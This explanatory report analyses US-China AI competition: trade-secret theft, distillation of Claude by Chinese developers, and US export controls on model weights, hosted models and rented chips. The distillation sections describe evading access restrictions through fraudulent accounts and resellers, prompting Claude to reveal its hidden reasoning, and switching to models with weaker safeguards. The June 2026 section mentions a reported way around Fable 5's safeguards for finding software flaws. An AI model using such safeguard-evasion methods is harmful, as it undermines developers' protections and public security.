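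Reports differ on how severe the sanctions are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) says they freeze the entities' American assets. But VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the Treasury put the five on its list for penalties short of a freeze. That listing makes a full freeze unlikely. Both report that Americans may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt.

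The sanctions can have had little effect on Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had described as defunct at his sentencing. MiraclePlus, which grew out of the Chinese branch of the American incubator Y Combinator, has more to lose. It has backed promising companies such as SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers. Other Chinese investors may now question founders more closely about where their technology came from. No court examined the evidence before the government imposed the sanctions, and if MiraclePlus is telling the truth, it has been punished for an investment it never made.

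### Companies and chip engineers

The FBI could arrest Ding because he was living in the United States, but Chinese state-owned companies are much harder to prosecute. In 2012 the Justice Department charged the Pangang Group with stealing DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had delivered the summons properly, then claimed immunity as an arm of the Chinese state, an argument it lost twice on appeal. The trial began on 7 July 2026, and six days later the department dropped the case for good without explaining why. Walter Liew, the engineer who sold Pangang the technology under contracts worth about $28 million, had received a 15-year sentence long before. The indictment alleged that Pangang had used the secrets to design production lines in China, and the prosecution did not reverse that.

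A company with offices in the United States has more reason to appear in an American court than one without. In 2020, for example, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn accused Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets from six American technology companies, and Huawei contested the charges in court.

Prosecutors can also do better by charging conspiracy. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. Because the crime is the agreement, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had the required intent when he copied each file.

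In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung managers, over the transfer of memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They said that one engineer copied details of hundreds of production steps by hand, which no monitoring of Samsung's network would have caught. By their account, CXMT used the information to become the first Chinese company to mass-produce that generation of memory. If they are right, the theft reduced China's lag in a component that every AI server needs.

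In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets of TSMC's most advanced process, the 2-nanometre, and sought sentences of up to 14 years. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that wanted to sell TSMC more equipment. The charges show that Taiwan is willing to treat chipmaking secrets as a matter of national security even when they leak to a friendly country, but they are not evidence of a leak to China.

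### How much stolen knowledge helps

Some of Google's files would have been more useful to a Chinese developer than others. The developer would need an advanced foundry to copy Google's AI chips, but its engineers could adapt the ideas in the software that coordinates thousands of chips to whatever chips the company already had. They would still have to understand why Google had designed the software as it did.

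Lohn makes a similar point about extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. He argues that a thief with the full designs would struggle to build one and struggle more to keep it running, because repairs depend on engineers' decades of experience. But he adds that companies are now writing much of this experience down so that AI agents can use it. Hackers could then steal some of the know-how that previously left a company only when employees left.

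The best estimate of what espionage is worth to a whole economy comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used a database in which East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged its informants' reports from 1970 to 1989. They assigned the reports to industries by keyword, then compared the flow of reports about each industry with later changes in the productivity gap between West and East Germany. They measured total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

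The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. The study estimated that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality reports, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. There were also signs that espionage displaced East Germany's own research. The spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. The result held up after adjustment for other forms of technology transfer, but a study of this kind cannot fully rule this out.

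Nobody can convert 6.3 points of industrial productivity into months of lag in AI, but the pattern probably applies to AI better than the number does. If thieves gain most when they are already near the frontier, stolen training methods should help Chinese model developers, who trail by months, more than stolen lithography designs help Chinese toolmakers, who are much further behind. East Germany's chip industry shows the limits of stealing manufacturing technology. After years of spying and smuggling in embargoed equipment, it presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988 but never managed to produce it in quantity.

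Enforcement is harder because a few good reports matter so much. A company could stop nearly every leak and still lose the one that mattered. The finding about domestic research applies less well to China. East Germany was a small, closed economy that spent scarce resources on copying, whereas China has a large research community, and its developers publish methods that Americans use. Stolen ideas are therefore more likely to add to Chinese research than to replace it.

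AI knowledge also loses its value faster than a recipe for steel or pigment does. A stolen training method can shorten a lag of four to eight months only if the thief uses it before everyone else has discovered or published it. Ding was sentenced more than three years after his last upload. Prosecution that slow may deter other engineers, but it cannot keep a particular method from a rival while the method is still new.

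## Distillation: training on another developer's model outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a rival's AI model a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can do this without taking anything from inside the rival's company. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, so that the student gives a high probability to the tokens the teacher chose. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the developer minimises

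L(θ) = −Σₜ log q_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q_θ is the probability the student gives to the next token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese academic reply to the US accusations, traces the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In that version the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. If the teacher gives one token 60 per cent and another 30, the student learns that the second was also a reasonable choice, which it could not learn from seeing only the first token in the text. An outside customer usually gets only the text, so its student model needs more examples to learn the same thing.

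Outsiders may also be unable to see the teacher's full reasoning. Recent models reason through a problem before answering, and Anthropic now gives customers a summary of that reasoning instead of the full text. Much of the alleged copying consists of attempts to make Claude, Anthropic's model, output its full reasoning. Developers can also use a teacher to grade the student's own attempts or to write practice tasks, but the formula above does not cover these uses.

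The law treats distillation very differently depending on whether the model's developer permitted it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, points out that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and that some sell distillation as a service. A company that secretly uses Claude's answers to train a competing model breaches Anthropic's terms of service. Stealing Claude's weights would be worse for Anthropic, because the thief would have the whole model, including its output probabilities, and could run it immediately. A distiller has only a sample of the model's behaviour and still has to train its own model.

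Fudan University accuses the United States of double standards. One of its examples is the American company Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. Fudan's better examples are Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT models without anyone in Washington calling it theft.

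### How much text is involved

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one prompt and its answer.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
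| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

The February figures total a little over 16 million exchanges, or about 32 billion tokens if each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only an assumption. The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. Rounded up to 200 million, that would be 400 billion tokens on the same assumption.

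The February and September totals are small compared with the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 14.8 trillion tokens for this stage. The February total is 0.2 per cent of that and the September total is 2.7 per cent. Each total also covers several companies, so Chinese developers cannot have got most of their training text from Claude.

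Later stages of training need far less text than pretraining. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model, released in January 2025, on about 800,000 examples. Moonshot's alleged total in the February count was four times that number, MiniMax's was 16 times, and DeepSeek's was less than a fifth. These totals look trivial next to pretraining data, but they are large for the stages where a model learns to reason, write code and use tools, the skills Anthropic says the Chinese companies were after.

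Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges has increased. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in a June letter about nearly 29 million exchanges since April. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed about six more weeks at its peak rate of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic probably also traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

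Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies put the total since 2024 at "billions of tokens". That would be an odd way to describe 400 billion, so the agencies may have counted only part of the traffic, or the assumption of 2,000 tokens may be too high.

### Accusations and denials

OpenAI complained about distillation early in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match OpenAI's reasoning model at a fraction of the cost. A year later, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google's security researchers reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes both accounts and adds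 that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It says the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

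The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum to federal agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable, but imposed no penalties. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* also quotes his warning that companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

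In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on his company's systems. Anthropic's September account gives little support to the charge about Fable. Anthropic said that Moonshot mostly used Opus, a different model, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai, which gave up.

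On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. No Russian developer appears in any of these accusations.

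A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot issued a narrower denial, telling China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained the model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic has an interest in the dispute. It competes with these companies, supports controls on chip exports, and argues that distillation explains progress that people wrongly take as proof that the controls have failed. Outsiders cannot inspect its logs, but OpenAI and Google described the same behaviour on their own systems, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented it. All three developers know least about what happened to the answers after they left their systems.

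### How much of China's progress it explains

Public evidence does not establish the September advisory's claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company's work, and that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied.

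The most useful public experiment comes from DeepSeek's own 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's answers, and that model solved about 73 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems it attempted itself, it solved 47 per cent. Learning from a stronger model worked better and took less computing power. But the fine-tuned model was far smaller than R1, and a large Chinese model already close to Claude has less to gain from each answer.

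Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, though it gives no figures. Fudan University argues that distillation cannot transfer a model's architecture or its efficiency, areas where DeepSeek and Alibaba have made real advances. That is correct, because Claude's answers do not reveal how Anthropic built the model, but it leaves open how much DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models learned about writing code from those answers.

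Distillation seems most likely to shorten the later stages of training for companies that can already build a good model. It also suits followers better than leaders, since nobody can distil a model before they can use it. But followers can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If such copying keeps Chinese models a few months closer to the frontier, it offsets part of any delay the chip controls cause.

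Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because training a model once on 400 billion tokens takes about 3 per cent of the computing power needed to pretrain it on 14.8 trillion. A chip shortage would hinder building the original model, or the reinforcement learning that often follows, more than it would hinder distillation.

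### Whether it breaks the law

Copyright is the weakest basis for a case. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when it upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture made by an AI system. Answers Claude writes in response to automated prompts are therefore unlikely to qualify. If a person contributed enough to count as the author, that person would be the customer, and Anthropic and OpenAI generally give customers any rights in the answers.

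American developers also have reason to avoid a copyright fight, because a ruling that developers need permission to train on other people's text would hurt them more than it would hurt DeepSeek. They defend their own use of books and websites as fair use. In June 2025, a California court accepted that training on lawfully acquired books could qualify, in a case against Anthropic. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

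A breach of contract is easier to establish in principle. Anthropic's terms forbid distillation and also forbid using Claude from China. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. If so, SenseTime may never have accepted the terms. If a company accepted them under a false name, Anthropic would have to prove who the customer was and then collect damages from a business whose assets are mostly in China.

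The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people entitled to use a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so a customer who signs up honestly and then distils the model has probably committed no crime under the act. Someone who gets in with a stolen password or access key, as Anthropic says resellers often do, has a much weaker defence. According to Just Security, this law may fit the distillation campaigns better than trade-secret law does, but any charges against people in China would be hard to enforce.

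Trade-secret law may also apply to distillation. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public, so an individual answer is probably not a secret, and the law allows reverse engineering. But the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover the use of fake accounts. In 2020 an appeals court considered a company that had used a program to collect millions of quotes from a competitor's public insurance website. The court held that taking so many quotes could be theft of the database behind them, even though anyone could get an individual quote for free. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely than its answers to qualify as a trade secret, because its owner tries to conceal it. No court has clearly decided whether distillation infringes intellectual property.

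The uncertainty matters because the government can impose sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) only where there has been a significant theft of trade secrets. IAPS wants Congress to declare that companies found to have carried out these campaigns are connected to such a theft. The government could then impose sanctions without waiting for a court to decide.

### The House bill and the Entity List

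Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to none. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify which companies in China, Russia and other countries of concern had extracted capabilities from closed American models, and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish the names, and a committee of officials would then vote on whether to add those named to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million through 2031.

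Supporters of H.R. 8283 saw the annual defence bill as a way to get it through Congress. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate was then deadlocked over whether to begin debate. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to add chip controls to the final text. They named four bills whose provisions were under discussion, and H.R. 8283 was not one of them. If Congress does not pass H.R. 8283 before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A second, milder bill, introduced in October, would have the government's standards institute work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

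The Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. The House China committee urged the department in April to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that such listings would be "on the table". The September advisory carried no penalties.

Z.ai's record suggests that a listing would not stop distillation. The Commerce Department put it on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic accuses it of running distillation campaigns against Claude 17 months later. A licence requirement is unlikely to stop someone who buys access to Claude under a false name, because they would not apply for a licence. Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek would do more to limit their supply of chips than to stop distillation. It might also make foreign customers and investors wary of them.

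### The first reports of delay

Reuters, relying on anonymous sources, reported on 27 November 2026 that efforts to prevent distillation had slowed two Chinese developers. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Two of them said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule. One blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. The November rule on overseas computing is unlikely to have caused the original delay, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing providers 90 days to obtain licences. The source expected the rule to cause a further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that same week. An increase that large can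 delay a model for ordinary engineering reasons.

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. A source said that the interval could grow to 12 months or longer, with Kimi K4 arriving around the middle of 2027. This forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. A second source said that safeguards against distillation had also slowed the company, but did not say by how much.

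This is not enough to estimate how many months the safeguards added. The two pressures also make each other worse. A developer that can no longer collect Claude's answers has to rely more on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power, just as that power becomes harder to rent.

People at a Chinese company might exaggerate the effect of US policy to excuse a late model. They have less reason to invent a dependence on distillation, which embarrasses their employers and, in Moonshot's case, is hard to reconcile with its public denial, so that part of the report deserves some weight. It is the best evidence so far that stopping distillation can slow a Chinese developer, though the size of the effect is unknown.

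The source who said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot also said that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Anthropic says that Z.ai similarly gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company, because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. A developer that can't distill the best model can therefore distill the second or third best, which may not set it back much if those models are only a few months behind.

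Stronger safeguards can also harm honest customers. The September advisory suggested that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started to share information about distillers, which should reduce such mistakes and make it harder for distillers to move from one company to another. But Just Security reports that this exchange has stayed limited because the companies' lawyers are unsure how much antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

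## Model weights and remote access

A company that distils Claude gets Claude's answers but not a copy of the model. Export law developed around goods and documents that cross borders, so it is unclear whether the law treats someone who uses a technology over a network as having received it.

In one sense, foreign customers who use a model remotely have not obtained the technology, because they cannot copy the model or take it apart, and the provider can cut them off at any time. But a government may care less about who possesses a technology than about what people do with it. If the worry is that a model can find flaws in banking software, a customer who uses it for one afternoon has already used the capability the government wanted to withhold.

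| | Downloading weights | Querying a hosted model | Renting chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A complete copy of the model | Answers | Computing time, and any model trained with it |
| Can the provider stop it later? | No | Yes | Yes, but the customer keeps what it has trained |
| Does it need a US licence (December 2026)? | Not if the developer has published the weights; otherwise only for certain users and uses | Generally not | Yes, above a threshold, if the customer is from China, Russia or another embargoed country |

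A rival that wants to build its own advanced AI gains nearly as much from renting chips as from owning them. A Chinese developer that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre can take the weights back to China, and the operator cannot recover them by ending the lease.

### The control on closed weights

The 4E091 control in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied to the weights of closed models whose training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations. A common estimate of that number is

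C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold was 30 times higher, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of American models.

A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, although companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could have used an exception. Two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. When BIS formally removed 4E091 in November 2026, it also removed a provision that had extended the control to weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

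A developer still needs a licence to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List. American developers also have commercial reasons not to give their best weights to Chinese competitors, so the removal of 4E091 mostly affects where they store copies. A company that serves Asian customers from a data centre in Singapore may keep the weights there, which could have required a licence under 4E091.

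The control never covered published weights, which fall under the general exclusion for published information. The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because guarding them would achieve little when a rival could download a better model. Congress could try to stop American developers from publishing weights, but the government would have to defend the ban against free-speech challenges. The ban also could not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, whose releases only the Chinese government can stop.

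### The cryptography precedent

The US government has tried before to control software that people can copy freely. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition, and American companies generally had to weaken their products before selling them abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon turned up overseas. Federal investigators examined his case for about three years and then dropped it without charges.

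The rules treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code, but not of a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as a set of books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing of encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls.

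The export controls on encryption had done some damage by then. The weakened products often used 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations. Many websites kept supporting export-grade encryption long after the law stopped requiring it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use it.

Published weights spread the same way PGP did, but they are harder to use. PGP ran on a home computer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At half a byte each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes, and a user would need about ten H200 chips just to hold them in memory. Closed weights differ from PGP in a more important way. Their owners want to keep them secret, and a control on them can work for as long as the owners succeed.

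### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and tried to control the use of a hosted model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An American company then reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Users could have used this workaround to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

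On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter requiring licences for foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions need a licence. BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and also present in other models.

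Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

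The order went well beyond the usual use of either power. Section 4817 calls for public comment when the government identifies such technologies, but a private letter allows none. The Act also defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify what Fable and Mythos were necessary for. On Mayer Brown's narrower reading, the department was worried about the attacks the models could write and was not claiming power over AI models in general.

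The risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence is also an odd reason to require a licence for a Canadian law firm. The government could answer that Chinese companies had allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, so an account's registration in Canada is weak evidence of who is using it. But that supports checking identities more than it supports restricting every foreigner.

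Anthropic could not apply the order selectively because it could estimate where a request came from but could not determine the user's nationality or immigration status. Many requests also arrive through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software query the model. In those cases, Anthropic may know which company the request came from but not the employee who made it. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and kept others, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

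On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and letting Anthropic's own foreign staff work with it again. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick granted no exemption for Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials may have trusted a short list of customers more than they trusted the safeguards. On 30 June the department withdrew the whole order, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

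The order lasted 18 days and is unlikely to have slowed Chinese developers much, since Anthropic already refused to sell to them. Anyone distilling the two models through false accounts would have lost access, but could have switched to another model.

### Whether remote use is an export

The June order also conflicted with what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been telling companies since 2009. In January of that year, BIS considered whether firms that rent out computing capacity were exporters and whether they had to ask about their customers' nationality. It concluded that the export regulations did not cover the service itself, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. DeButts (2014) notes that this holds only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology while providing the service.

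In a second opinion, in January 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences merely because foreign employees maintained the systems that held its customers' data. In 2014 a company asked BIS about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading. DeButts describes the reply as completing the explanation of how providers could serve users abroad without export authorisation. A hosted language model seems very similar to that kind of software.

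BIS can change its position, but there are signs that it doubted its authority. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control remote access to chips and other items, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Asking for a power makes it harder for an agency to argue in court that it already had it, though agencies sometimes support a bill just to remove doubt. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

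Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion's central claim was that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion had to argue this because the Act rules out the usual way to challenge an agency's decision.

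The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the legal question. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, unless the government seems likely to issue it again. The department can therefore send a similar letter to another developer without a precedent against it.

### The November rule on rented chips

The law had also been unclear about rented chips. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were for a company headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), a legal commentary on the November rule, links these imports to smuggling and to data centres built to sell computing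 to China.

The November rule targeted this trade. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese, Russian or other restricted customers. The National Law Review converts this limit into 758 H100 or H200 chips, or 334 of the newer B200. The limit applies to a data centre's combined total for all such customers, and BIS counts data centres that share their work over a network as one.

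This is too little computing power to train a frontier model but enough for smaller training runs and experiments. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that calculates as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. On 757 chips, just under the limit, the run would take almost five months. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 years. A Chinese company could also rent chips in several unconnected data centres, but this would suit separate experiments better than one large training run.

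BIS also reads its 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

- A centre with 600 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company provides only 6.3 million TPP, but the customer uses two-thirds of the centre, so the older test applies.
- A centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to Chinese companies provides 15.8 million TPP, so the new test applies even though they use only a tenth of it.

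BIS says that the older test has been in force since 2023 and that companies that broke it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion when it rented out its chips could now, in principle, face penalties.

The legal basis for the new test is firmer than it was for the June order, because BIS is controlling what happens to chips that it already regulates. The difficult case is a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on Chinese customers. The chips stay in the same building with the same owner, but BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", which the Export Control Reform Act defines to include a change in an item's end use. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without a new law.

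The 90-day period for existing providers ends on 17 February 2027, and those without a licence by then "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. It exempts recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company still needs a licence if its data centre in Malaysia will give Chinese customers more than the permitted amount of computing.

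BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. The data centre must provide computing power only for such a system, and the exporter must report the arrangement. But the chips that rank products can also train a language model, and an operator cannot easily tell which of the two a customer is using them for.

The rule covers only foreign data centres, so a Chinese company can apparently rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering it. An American operator could watch such a customer more closely, but the new rule doesn't require it to. By contrast, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that abroad the rule applies even to a permitted customer that uses the computing power to train models for restricted companies.

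The rule first affected suppliers and Moonshot. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Business Times. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The company rents its training compute, mostly abroad, and a source with knowledge of its operations said capacity within China could not make up the shortfall.

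Moonshot is now looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The threshold applies in Europe too, so moving there would help only if Moonshot stayed below it or found operators that were licensed or willing to break the rule. If BIS grants licences freely, the rule will cause little delay. If it refuses most, Moonshot's next models will be a good test of whether a leading Chinese developer can do without rented American chips.

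### Stolen weights

Controls on access fail if someone steals the model's weights. A thief needs no account and can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Copying Kimi K3's weights, an estimated 1.4 terabytes, would take about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The advantage from one theft would fade, because weights do not reveal the data and methods that produced them and leading developers keep building better models. If Chinese developers trail by seven months, a model stolen on the day of its release would be better than anything they could build for about seven months. They might match it sooner by distilling it, since nobody could limit their queries. They would still need chips to run it, but a military hacking unit needs far fewer than a company with millions of customers.

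Every authorised copy of a model's weights could leak. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The trusted partners in the June episode had access to a hosted model, which is much safer than giving them the weights.

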